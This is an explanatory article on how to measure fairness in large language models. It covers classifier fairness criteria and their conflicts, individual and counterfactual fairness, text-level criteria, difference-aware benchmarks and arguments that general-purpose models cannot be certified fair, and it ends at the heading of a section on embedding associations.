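# Measuring Fairness in Large Language Models: Embeddings, Probabilities and Generated Text

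## Fairness in classification, and what a language model lets you measure

In machine learning, a system is fair by a stated criterion if its behaviour does not differ between people in the ways the criterion rules out. Researchers first wrote such criteria for classifiers, programs that put each person into one of a few categories, such as "hire" or "reject". A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It can also act as a classifier, for example when an employer asks it whether a CV deserves an interview. But people mostly use language models to write, and "the same rate of yes for men and women" has no obvious meaning for paragraphs. Much of the work of measuring bias in language models therefore goes into finding a number to use in place of the yes or no.

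Most of the working vocabulary comes from *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024). A social group is a set of people who share an identity trait, such as gender, race, religion or age, and that trait is called the protected attribute. Women, for example, are a social group, and the protected attribute is gender. Many of the boundaries between groups are social conventions that people contest, so a tester who sorts names or pronouns into groups has already taken a position on them. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that drawing these boundaries can reinforce them, but they do so because nobody can find a disparity between groups without first naming the groups.

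The same survey divides harms into two kinds. Representational harm lies in how a system portrays or serves a group, for instance by stereotyping it. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote letters of recommendation for two fictitious people, calling Kelly "warm and amiable" and Joseph a "natural leader and role model". Allocational harm is an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities, such as when a CV-screening model turns down women more often than equally qualified men. Representational harm can lead to allocational harm, since an employer who reads those two letters may well promote Joseph. The distinction matters for measurement because allocation produces decisions that can be counted, and the classical criteria all start from those counts.

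### Group fairness

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to come out about equal across social groups. With S for the statistic and G and G′ for any two groups, the condition is

|S(G) − S(G′)| ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is the largest gap the tester will tolerate. The definition leaves S open. It might be accuracy, or the share of applicants a classifier accepts, or an error rate, and two people who both demand group fairness can be demanding different things.

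Let Y be the truth about a person (1 if qualified, 0 if not) and Ŷ the classifier's decision (1 if it selects the person). Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1), to be the same in every group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds, which requires both the true positive rate (the share of qualified people who are selected) and the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people who are selected) to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates. Equal precision, which Chouldechova (2017) calls predictive parity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires the share of selected people who are qualified, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), to be the same in every group.

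Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Of the A applicants 50 are qualified, of the B applicants 30. A classifier picks 80% of the qualified people and, by mistake, 20% of the unqualified ones, in both groups alike. Sorting each group by truth and decision gives what statisticians call a confusion matrix:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives) | 40 | 24 |
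| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 10 | 6 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives) | 10 | 14 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives) | 40 | 56 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Equalized odds holds exactly, and the other two criteria fail. A qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group. But the classifier selects 50% of A and only 38% of B, and 80% of the selected candidates from A are qualified, compared with 63% of those from B (24 of 38).

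The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for the gap in selection rates, found in US hiring regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) and, for federal contractors, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 38/50, or 0.76, so the classifier falls below the threshold. The rule may soon lose some of its official standing. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines that contain the rule. Final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027, and other agencies would remain free to apply the guidelines. The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according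 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Comparing selection rates by their ratio can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by their difference. The 12-point gap in the example would pass with ε at 0.15, but it fails the four-fifths rule. Selection rates of 5% and 3% are only two points apart, but they also fail the rule because their ratio is 0.60.

If the employer leaves group A as it is, no adjustment to the classifier for group B can make all the measures match. With 24 true positives in B, matching A's precision of 0.80 allows only 6 false positives. The false positive rate in B then drops to 6/70, about 0.09, compared with 0.20 in A. The selection rate in B also drops, to 30%, which makes the four-fifths ratio worse. If the employer instead matches the selection rates, it must select 50 people from B, where only 30 are qualified. At least 20 of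 the 50 will be unqualified, so precision in B cannot rise above 0.60, and the false positive rate cannot fall below 20/70, about 0.29.

Even a flawless classifier would select 50 people from A and 30 from B, and so would violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection, and also object that parity is too easy to satisfy, because an employer can choose carefully from one group and carelessly from the other and still match the percentages. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build up a bad track record and justify later discrimination. However, Chouldechova considers the criterion well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, though hard to justify for predicting crime.

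### Why the criteria conflict

The trouble in the example comes from the base rates, the shares of each group that are truly qualified: 50% and 30%. Chouldechova puts the dependence into one equation. With p for the base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group B this gives 0.3/0.7 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.8, which is 0.20, as expected. If precision is the same in both groups but p differs, the ratio of FPR to TPR differs between the groups, so at least one of the error rates must differ too. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a precision of exactly 1.

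The equation explains why both sides were right in a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. The data from Broward County, Florida, cover 6,150 Black and white defendants, whose recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39% respectively. When base rates differ this much, any cut-off for "high risk" that gives both groups equal precision must give them unequal error rates.

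Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three fairness conditions for systems that output probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% are positive. The average score of truly positive people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of truly negative people. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

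The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the negative people and y that of the positive people, each the same in both groups. Then

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

If x = 0 and y = 1, prediction is perfect and the equation holds for any p. Otherwise, the equation has only one solution for p, so two groups with the same x and y must also have the same p. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a system nearly meets all three conditions, its predictions must be nearly perfect or the groups' base rates must be nearly equal. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so the same limit applies to a panel of human judges.

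A tester can sometimes avoid the conflict by how they build the test data. If every CV appears twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, the two groups contain the same number of qualified applicants, and all the criteria can hold at once. With real applicants, the proportion who are qualified may differ between the groups.

### Individual fairness

A tester can compute any of these group statistics from a table with three columns: group, truth and decision. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious and prove that situations with different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can produce the same table. The truth column may also be wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Heavier policing of a neighbourhood produces more arrests there, and "no arrest"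 means only that the police did not catch anyone. Equalizing error rates against such a label leaves the bias in place. Parity between whole groups can also hide disparity within them. For example, a firm can select men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, while rejecting nearly all Black women.

Individual fairness gives up group averages and compares people two at a time. People who are similar for the purpose at hand should receive similar treatment. Dwork and colleagues made the idea exact. A classifier M assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x), and for every pair of people x and x′ it must satisfy

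D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between the two people for the task, and D is the distance between the distributions of outcomes they face. One choice for D is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the absolute difference between their chances of a yes.

Suppose one applicant has six years of experience and another has five, and the classifier gives them a 70% and a 50% chance of an interview. D is then 0.20, which is unfair if it exceeds d. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) works through a hiring case in which d is calculated from differences in attributes such as job experience, each divided by the largest difference in the dataset, and then checks every pair of applicants against the inequality. If experience is the only attribute and the largest difference is 20 years, d is 1/20, or 0.05,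 and the classifier is unfair. If the largest difference is four years, d is 0.25, and these two applicants are treated fairly.

Choosing d is the hard part, because the mathematics does not determine which d is right. It requires deciding, in numbers, what ought to count as relevant, such as whether a career break makes a candidate less suitable, or whether the same test score means the same thing from a rich school and a poor one. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying access to such a metric is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagine that a regulator might impose one, or a civil rights organisation propose one, and that it would stay public and open to revision. They expect machine learning to help with distances within a group, but think human insight may be needed for distances between groups, where discrimination is at issue. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded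 Awareness* (2018) reduces the work by asking a panel of experts to score only a small sample of pairs. The resulting guarantee is weaker, because no sample can ensure that the inequality holds for every pair.

Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. If d places most of group A far from most of group B, a classifier can treat the groups very differently on average and still satisfy the inequality for every pair of people. A classifier that gives everyone the same odds also satisfies it trivially. Language models add a further difficulty, because D must compare distributions over paragraphs.

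### Counterfactual fairness, and swapping a word

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in another world. By the definition of Kusner and colleagues, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To say what "would have been" means, they need a causal model. It consists of observed features X, hidden background factors U, and equations for how each observed variable depends on the others and on U. The computation then has three steps. Infer what the person's background factors probably are from the observed facts. Set the group G to another value. Recompute everything that depends on it, including the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative group g′,

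P(Ŷ[G←g] = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ[G←g′] = y | X = x, G = g)

where Ŷ[G←g′] is the prediction after the group changes to g′ and its effects have worked through.

"Counterfactual Fairness" uses car insurance as an example. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of a certain race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer who charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that race, even without using race as an input. In the counterfactual world where the driver's race is different, the car may well be a different colour, which would change the price.

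Swapping a word is a much smaller intervention. Replacing "Joseph" with "Kelly" at the top of a CV leaves everything below the name unchanged, including the sports, schools and career breaks that gender may have influenced. The insurance case shows that the two tests can give opposite results. The insurer who prices on car colour alone passes a swap test, because changing the race on the form doesn't change the price, but fails counterfactual fairness. If the insurer instead predicts accidents from race and colour together in a linear model, the race term cancels the part of the colour preference that has nothing to do with aggression, and Kusner and colleagues show that the result is counterfactually fair. But the insurer now fails the swap test, because changing the race on the form while leaving the colour the same changes the price.

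People who test language models still swap words, mainly because nobody has a credible set of equations for how gender shapes a cover letter. Kusner and colleagues call specifying the equations a strong assumption. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world, and these choices are open to dispute. For language models, a counterfactual pair therefore usually means two inputs that are identical except for the social group they mention or imply. Invariance requires the outputs for both inputs to be the same, by some stated comparison. It is one of several criteria that Gallegos and colleagues have adapted to language models.

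### From text to vectors, probabilities and text again

A language model processes text in stages, and a tester can take measurements at each stage. The model first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training tends to place tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, so distances between embeddings reflect meaning. They also reflect associations in the training text, so "nurse" may be closer to "she" than to "he". The embeddings then pass through layers that mix in information from the surrounding words, so the vector for "bank" ends up different in "river bank" and "savings bank". Averaging these contextual embeddings is one way to represent a whole sentence.

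The model uses its final vectors to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. GPT-type models do this for the next token, using all the text to its left, while BERT-type models do it for a missing token, using the words on both sides. For a left-to-right model, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence, so a tester can measure the probability of a sentence even if the model would never have written it unprompted.

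To produce text, the system draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches a stop signal or a length limit. Decoding settings control how tokens are drawn. The best known is temperature, T. Dividing the scores by T before the softmax has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they sum to 1.

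The same model scores can produce different pronoun frequencies, depending on how the system chooses tokens. Suppose that after "The nurse said that" a model gives "she" a probability of 0.6, "he" 0.3 and "they" 0.1. At temperature 1, "she" appears twice as often as "he". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and "she" appears four times as often. If the system always takes the most probable token, "he" never appears.

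### Three families of measures

Gallegos and colleagues sort bias measures by the stage at which they apply. Embedding-based measures use vectors, typically by computing distances between the vectors for group words and those for trait or job words. Probability-based measures use the probabilities the model assigns to words or sentences. Generated-text measures use what the model writes in response to prompts, and they also need a scorer to turn each text into a number or label. The scorer can be a word list, a classifier, another language model, or a person.

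Which of these a tester can compute depends first of all on access:

| Access to the model | Embedding-based | Probability-based | Generated-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (the developer has published the model's learned parameters) | yes | yes | yes |
| An interface that returns probabilities | no | yes, for the tokens it reports | yes |
| An interface that returns text only | no | no | yes |

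For the middle row, an interface may report probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, which is enough to compare "he" with "she" in many contexts but not to score an arbitrary sentence. Outsiders generally can't access the internal representations of closed models. Doan and colleagues conclude that a tester has to judge such models by how their output varies with the prompt. A tester can still estimate the probability of a short answer by sampling enough times, but the estimate holds only for the decoding settings used.

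Generated text is worth evaluating even for people with better access to the model, because some biases exist only at the level of a passage. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish local bias, such as a difference in the next-word probabilities after "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for", from global bias, which is a property of a whole span of text, such as its sentiment. The letter for Kelly may contain no improbable or objectionable token, and the pattern appears only when someone compares it with the letter for Joseph.

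Much of the literature divides bias differently, into intrinsic bias, which is in the pre-trained model itself, and extrinsic bias, which appears in a particular task such as classifying biographies. Gallegos and colleagues do not build on this division because most metrics can measure either kind.

They do insist on separating the dataset from the metric. The dataset is the set of inputs, which largely determines which groups and harms a test covers. The metric is the rule that turns the model's response to those inputs into a score. Writers often use one name for both. CrowS-Pairs, which Nangia and colleagues published in 2020, is a set of sentence pairs about stereotypes, such as "My mom spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving" and the same sentence with "dad". It came with a probability-based metric, so people speak of a model's "CrowS-Pairs score". But All Unmasked Likelihood, a probability-based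 metric that Kaneko and Bollegala published in 2022, uses the same pairs and can give the same model a different score. Two CrowS-Pairs scores are therefore comparable only if the same metric produced both.

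## Choosing what fairness should mean for a given use

Before computing anything, someone who tests a language model for bias needs to decide what the model will be used for, who might be harmed and how, which groups to compare, and what result would count as fair. They should decide in this order because each answer narrows the next. Gallegos and colleagues complain that much research skips the second step and assumes that a model's output should not depend on the social group in the input, without saying who is harmed if it does or why that would be wrong.

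In *Bring Your Own Prompts*, Bouchard (2024) defines a use case as a model together with a population of prompts, such as clinical notes with an instruction to summarise them. In Bouchard's experiments, GPT-4o produced toxic text in 18.1% of its responses to prompts chosen because they tend to provoke it, and in 0.3% of its responses to harmless ones. The choice of model mattered too, since the five models' rates on the provocative prompts ranged from 18.1% to 64.5%. But a good score on one set of prompts did not predict the score on the other. Changing the prompts can also change the result of a fairness audit. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) found that an audit of a single model would flag every group they tested if the prompts asked for story continuations, and no group if they asked for HR memos.

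When an employer uses a model to screen CVs, applicants are the people at risk, the harm is allocational, and the groups to compare are probably those that employment law protects. The mistake that hurts applicants most is rejecting someone qualified.

When a model retrieves documents, it may give the searcher a slanted picture, such as a page of results about men for a query that mentioned no gender. The results also matter to the people the documents describe and to the writers, who depend on readers finding their work.

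When a model writes stories, the harm is representational rather than a matter of who gets a job, and it builds up over many texts. One story about a female nurse is unobjectionable, but a thousand nurse stories without a man amount to a stereotype, so a tester has to compare large numbers of stories.

When a model advises a user, the user is the one at risk, and the harm can be of either kind. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of a question about how a data engineer should get started. The answer for a male engineer focuses on finding useful data sources, while the answer for a female engineer focuses on developing technical skills, as if she lacked them.

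Gallegos and colleagues hold that no definition of fairness is right for every case, and that people affected by the same application may want different definitions. When a model sorts people into categories, as in CV screening, the fairness criteria for classifiers apply unchanged. For other kinds of output, they offer five criteria.

### Five criteria for text

**Fairness through unawareness** requires that the social group play no explicit part. If X is an input, X∖A the same input with every word that identifies a group removed, and M the model, then

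M(X) = M(X∖A)

Bouchard uses the same name when the prompts contain no group words, which is easier to check. "Write a story about a nurse" meets this condition whatever the model writes. Under either definition, a model can still pick up the group from a proxy, such as the name of a women's college on a CV.

**Invariance** requires M(Xᵢ) and M(Xⱼ) to be identical under a stated comparison, where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are a counterfactual pair that mention groups i and j. The choice of comparison can decide the result. Bouchard gave GPT-4o pairs of openings such as "The man should work as" and "The woman should work as". The sentiment of the responses did not differ between the two groups (a gap of 0.000), but their average similarity in meaning was only 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match. Two responses to the same prompt also differ, so a tester needs to know how much they vary before attributing low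 similarity to the change of group.

**Equal social group associations** requires that a neutral word be equally likely whichever group the text is about. For every neutral word w, with Aᵢ and Aⱼ standing for the words that refer to the two groups,

P(w | Aᵢ) = P(w | Aⱼ)

"Neutral" here means that the word should have nothing to do with the group, and Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on one's worldview.

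**Equal neutral associations** runs in the other direction. In a neutral context W, the words for different groups must be equally likely, so that "he" and "she" have the same chance after "The nurse said that":

P(aᵢ | W) = P(aⱼ | W)

The formula printed in the survey has aᵢ on both sides, so every model would satisfy it. This is a typo, and the second term should refer to group j.

A model can satisfy one of these two kinds of equality without the other. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories, 800 about men and 200 about women, and makes 5% of the characters in each group nurses. "Nurse" is then equally likely for both groups, so the model satisfies equal social group associations for that word. But 40 of the nurses are men and only 10 are women, so the groups are not equally represented among nurses. The two criteria agree only if the groups appear equally often overall.

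**Replicated distributions** requires the model to match a reference dataset D instead of treating groups equally. For every neutral word w and group G, the probability in the generated text Ŷ must equal the probability in the reference:

P(w | G) in Ŷ = P(w | G) in D

The last three criteria derive from group fairness, because they concern rates over many texts. Equal social group associations is the criterion closest to demographic parity, but it measures how often a word appears rather than how often people are selected. Replicated distributions also uses group rates, but it compares each group with an outside target and does not require parity between groups.

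Invariance derives from individual fairness, which limits how much two people's outcomes may differ by how much the people themselves differ for the task. Invariance sets the distance between the two members of a counterfactual pair to zero, so their outcomes must be the same. Unawareness does the same for an input and its redacted copy. If unawareness holds for both members of a pair, so does invariance, because the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence become identical once the pronouns are removed. Invariance does not imply unawareness, since a model could respond the same way to "he" and "she" but differently when the pronoun is missing.

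### Fifty nurses or eighty-five

Suppose 85% of the nurses in the reference data are women, and a tester asks a model for 100 stories about a nurse. The model satisfies equality (in the form of equal neutral associations) if 50 of the nurses in the stories are women, and replication if 85 are, so it cannot satisfy both. The survey's formula for replication uses the probability of the word given the group. This example instead uses the share of nurses who are women, because a tester can count that in a set of nurse stories.

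Relaxing the criteria doesn't help much. The midpoint between the two targets is 67.5%, so a model could pass both tests only if each allowed a deviation of at least 17.5 percentage points. A model that made 68 of the 100 nurses women would fail both under any ordinary tolerance. Unawareness and invariance can't be used to choose between the targets either, because the prompt mentions no group to remove or swap. A model that made all 100 nurses women would violate neither criterion.

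The choice depends on what the stories are for. A publisher of children's books may want half the nurses to be men because few real nurses are. A company that generates realistic training scenarios for a hospital may want the characters to match the demographics of the hospital's staff. Replicating real proportions also requires choosing a reference. National labour statistics, the staff of one hospital and the model's training text can give different percentages, and each reflects any discrimination that helped produce it.

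The same problem arises in retrieval. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) call it an open question whether a search for "CEO" should return equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among CEOs where the searcher lives. Unless a tester says which of these counts as fair, finding that 70% of the results are men doesn't show whether the search is fair.

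### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Most tests treat fairness as equal treatment by default. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring social groups. They argue that this confuses two meanings of "discriminate": to tell groups apart, and to treat them unjustly. The United States has historically drafted only men, so a model that gives the same answer about men and women gets the law wrong. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to suggest actors for the role of the last emperor of China without relying on stereotypes, and the first name on its list was Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor.

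They also sort tests by the kind of answer required. A descriptive test covers the world as it is, so facts determine the right answer. A normative test covers what should be done, so its author has to state the values behind the answer key. A correlation test, such as comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", doesn't specify whether the text should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the components they reviewed were of this kind. The nurse stories would be too, unless the request specified which of the two they should reflect.

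Their own suite has eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative. The descriptive ones cover the religious make-up of countries, the make-up of occupations, US law, and religious persecution as grounds for asylum. The normative ones cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action in employment, and cultural appropriation. Each benchmark has 2,000 multiple-choice questions, and the options are one group, the other group, or no difference. The right answer is a group in half of the questions and "no difference" in the other half. One pair of questions concerns a costume contest with a cash prize. The model should answer that a Caucasian American, rather than a Lakota tribal member, should avoid wearing a war bonnet, but that both are equally free to wear a tiara.

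Two scores come out of this design. Among the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the wrong group, and C "no difference". Among the 1,000 that call for equal treatment, let D and E be the numbers of times it picks the first or the second group anyway. Then

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware measures how often a model correctly distinguishes between groups when it should, and CtxtAware falls when the model distinguishes between them when it should not. Suppose a model answers correctly on 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and wrongly picks a group on 200 of 1,000 questions that don't. It scores 0.60 on DiffAware and 0.75 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores a third on both. A model that always picked a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score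 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware, so neither score means much without the other.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from five families in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two established benchmarks, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new suite. Across the ten models, better results on a general knowledge test went with higher CtxtAware, but general knowledge was unrelated to DiffAware. Instructions to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being told to be unbiased.

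Newer models have the same weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative benchmarks on ten models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 17% on harmful assumptions, 27% on offensive statements, 40% on cultural appropriation and 77% on affirmative action. When they asked it the affirmative action questions again with three follow-up prompts, two of which told it to avoid bias, its average score fell from 77% to 25%.

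Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognise the relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. To test this, they asked each model whether group membership mattered in the question before asking for an answer. This produced the highest DiffAware in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, but DiffAware can rise even when a model gets more questions wrong. On affirmative action, GLM-5.1's DiffAware rose from 12% to 79% and its accuracy over all 2,000 questions rose from 55% to 71%, which supports their explanation. GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware rose from 77% to 90%, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. It had judged group membership relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only half, so the change mostly made it more likely to pick a group whether or not the question called for it.

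Another objection to the normative scores is that they depend on agreement with the values in the answer key. The affirmative action benchmark counts an answer as correct if it favours extra effort for a minority group in well-paid occupations where that group is underrepresented. A model that consistently opposed affirmative action would score zero on DiffAware, even if it could report the labour statistics accurately. Wang and colleagues publish the value behind each normative benchmark, invite users to choose the ones that suit their purpose, and advise against averaging over all eight. Testers can also compare the affirmative action result with the descriptive one on occupations, which should help to show whether a model scores low because it can't identify the underrepresented groups or because it doesn't favour extra effort for them.

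The descriptive benchmarks are harder to dispute, but they also have limits. The legal questions reflect US law at the end of 2024 and are based on 66 hand-collected scenarios, reworded to produce more questions. Scores also vary with the form of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports DiffAware scores between 0.32 and 0.42 for one model on the religion questions, depending on which of 22 prompt combinations the tester used.

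### When the group should not matter

Invariance is still a reasonable criterion for a task where the group is irrelevant. Bouchard's example is a system that summarises CVs. If changing "he" to "she" makes the summary leave out a promotion, we can tell that something has gone wrong without a theory of historical disadvantage. The test is also easy to run because it needs no record of who was truly qualified, no reference dataset and no agreement about the right share of women in a profession.

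Wang and colleagues do not dispute this, and half of their questions reward equal treatment. They object to requiring it regardless of context. DiscrimEval, one benchmark they criticise, applies the same rule to loans and dating. It is widely considered fair to treat two loan applicants equally if they differ only in gender, but few people would call someone unfair for being willing to date only one gender, or only people near their own age.

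Another of their results supports starting from invariance. They tried prompts that encouraged models to take differences into account, including one that explained that treating groups fairly does not mean treating them the same. DiffAware rose on the normative benchmarks, but CtxtAware generally fell because the models also began to treat groups differently where they shouldn't have. An employer who gives a model general permission to consider gender therefore can't rely on it to do so only when there is a good reason.

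Fairness may need to be defined separately for different details within a single use. In a CV, one swap should leave the output unchanged, while another might reasonably change it. Stanford Law School's *AI's Fairness Problem*, an article about research by Wang and colleagues, contrasts membership of "Women in STEM" and "Men in STEM" groups, which have different connotations, with women's and men's tennis, which should count the same. A swap test that changes every "women" to "men" would treat both pairs alike. One way to handle this is to list, before running the test, each swap that may legitimately change the output and why. Any other swap that changes the output then counts as a failure.

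For classification, Bouchard adds a rule for choosing which error rate to compare across groups. If a decision helps people, as an interview offer does, the harmful mistake is to leave out someone who should have been helped, so the tester compares false negative rates. Equal false negative rates mean equal true positive rates, which is the criterion of equal opportunity. If a decision punishes people, the harmful mistake is to punish someone who should have been left alone, so the tester compares false positive rates.

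Applied to the four uses, the criteria come out roughly as follows:

| Use | Main criterion | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs | Equal opportunity for the decision, invariance for any summary of the CV | Law or policy that calls for equal selection rates points to demographic parity |
| Retrieving documents | Equal neutral associations, for queries that mention no group | A searcher who wants to know how things are needs replication of a named reference |
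| Writing stories | Equal neutral associations for who appears, equal social group associations for how they are described | A request for realism, or a historical setting, points to replication |
| Advising a user | Invariance, where the group is irrelevant to the question | Where law, medicine or other facts differ by group, the advice should differ correctly |

For the last row, what fairness should mean can change within a single conversation. Advice on negotiating a salary may call for invariance, while advice on a medicine may properly depend on whether the user is pregnant. Testing an assistant that infers facts about its users from hints, such as a name, is a separate problem.

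### Can one model be fair in every use?

All of this assumes that the tester knows the use, but developers sell general-purpose models for uses that nobody has listed. Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can assure a buyer that such a model is fair for every use, though a buyer might reasonably want that assurance. They argue that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair in the rigorous sense developed for narrow systems, even on a single nontrivial measure, and that better data or measurement would not change this. They give four reasons.

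Fairness through unawareness, which means withholding sensitive attributes such as gender from a model, is hard to apply to language models. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants, but the text used to train a language model has no such column. Anthis and colleagues imagine a story in which Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Text also contains subtler traces, such as dialect or how often a writer uses "I", from which models can predict age, location and gender well. Outsiders also know too little about the training data to check whether anyone has removed these traces.

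This argument is convincing about training data, but less convincing against unawareness as Gallegos and colleagues define it, which concerns the input to a finished model. An employer can remove names and pronouns from CVs before giving them to a model, and can measure whether doing so changes the decisions. This reduces the information the model has about gender but doesn't eliminate it, because the proxies remain.

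For people who produce content, fairness in search often means getting an equitable share of exposure. This still makes sense when a chatbot answers "coffee shops in San Francisco", because the user will go to one of the shops. But a model can answer "How are coffee beans roasted?" from what websites have published without sending anyone to them. No website then gets any exposure, so there are no shares to compare. That makes the criterion useless here, but fairness to producers may still be possible, since one could ask instead whether the system credits or pays them.

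The third and most important reason is the variety of contexts. Group fairness is always defined within some population, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues (2021) that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations to which someone might apply it. Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar people are, and the right measure for loans is wrong for medical triage. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model, which is hard to build even for one task. Requirements can also conflict between contexts. A lender may have to ignore gender, but someone who wants help with an email about a workplace conflict may need the model to take gender into account. Removing all information that is sensitive in any context would make the model much less useful in every context.

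This step shows that no single rule about gender fits every context, but a language model doesn't have to follow a single rule, because the prompt usually gives it some of the context. A model could in principle ignore gender in the loan application and take it into account in the email. Anthis and colleagues call such precise changes infeasible "with current methods", but they suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to apply whatever kind of fairness the context requires. The results on difference awareness suggest that models can't yet do this reliably, but they are far from proving it impossible.

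The last reason is that fairness does not compose, meaning that two fair components can make an unfair system. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and two models each approve 50 of the men and 50 of the women, so each satisfies demographic parity. The employer interviews only those whom both models approve. If the models approve the same 50 men but have only 20 approved women in common, the employer interviews 50 men and 20 women. Many products chain models together, for example by having one rewrite a request before another draws the picture. Certifying that each part is fair therefore does little to show that the whole is fair, but a tester can measure the whole directly.

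Together, the four reasons rule out a general certificate of fairness, and the third alone would be enough. The word "impossibility" in the title is stronger than the argument supports. Anthis and colleagues state that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions might get round the obstacles, and that nobody has yet measured how far a model can partly satisfy the existing criteria in practice. They still recommend evaluations, tied to a specific context and its harms, and ask developers to share information about how people use their models so that outsiders can design such tests.

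Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They decline to prescribe outcomes, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because the context is unknown when a company releases a general-purpose model. They argue that the company that provides the model should study how its development choices affect fairness and disclose whom it supplies. The business that builds the model into a product should run the evaluations and disclose what it knows about its users, because it is closer to the people affected.

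A public chatbot fits this division badly, because the company that deploys it doesn't know how people will use it either. Bouchard's method requires a representative sample of prompts, and nobody can draw one without knowing what the public will type. For such systems, Bouchard recommends scoring responses as they are produced and passing doubtful ones to a person. An outside tester without access to live conversations can still test one use of the chatbot, such as career advice to people who state their gender, and report a result for that use alone.

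## Measuring associations between embeddings

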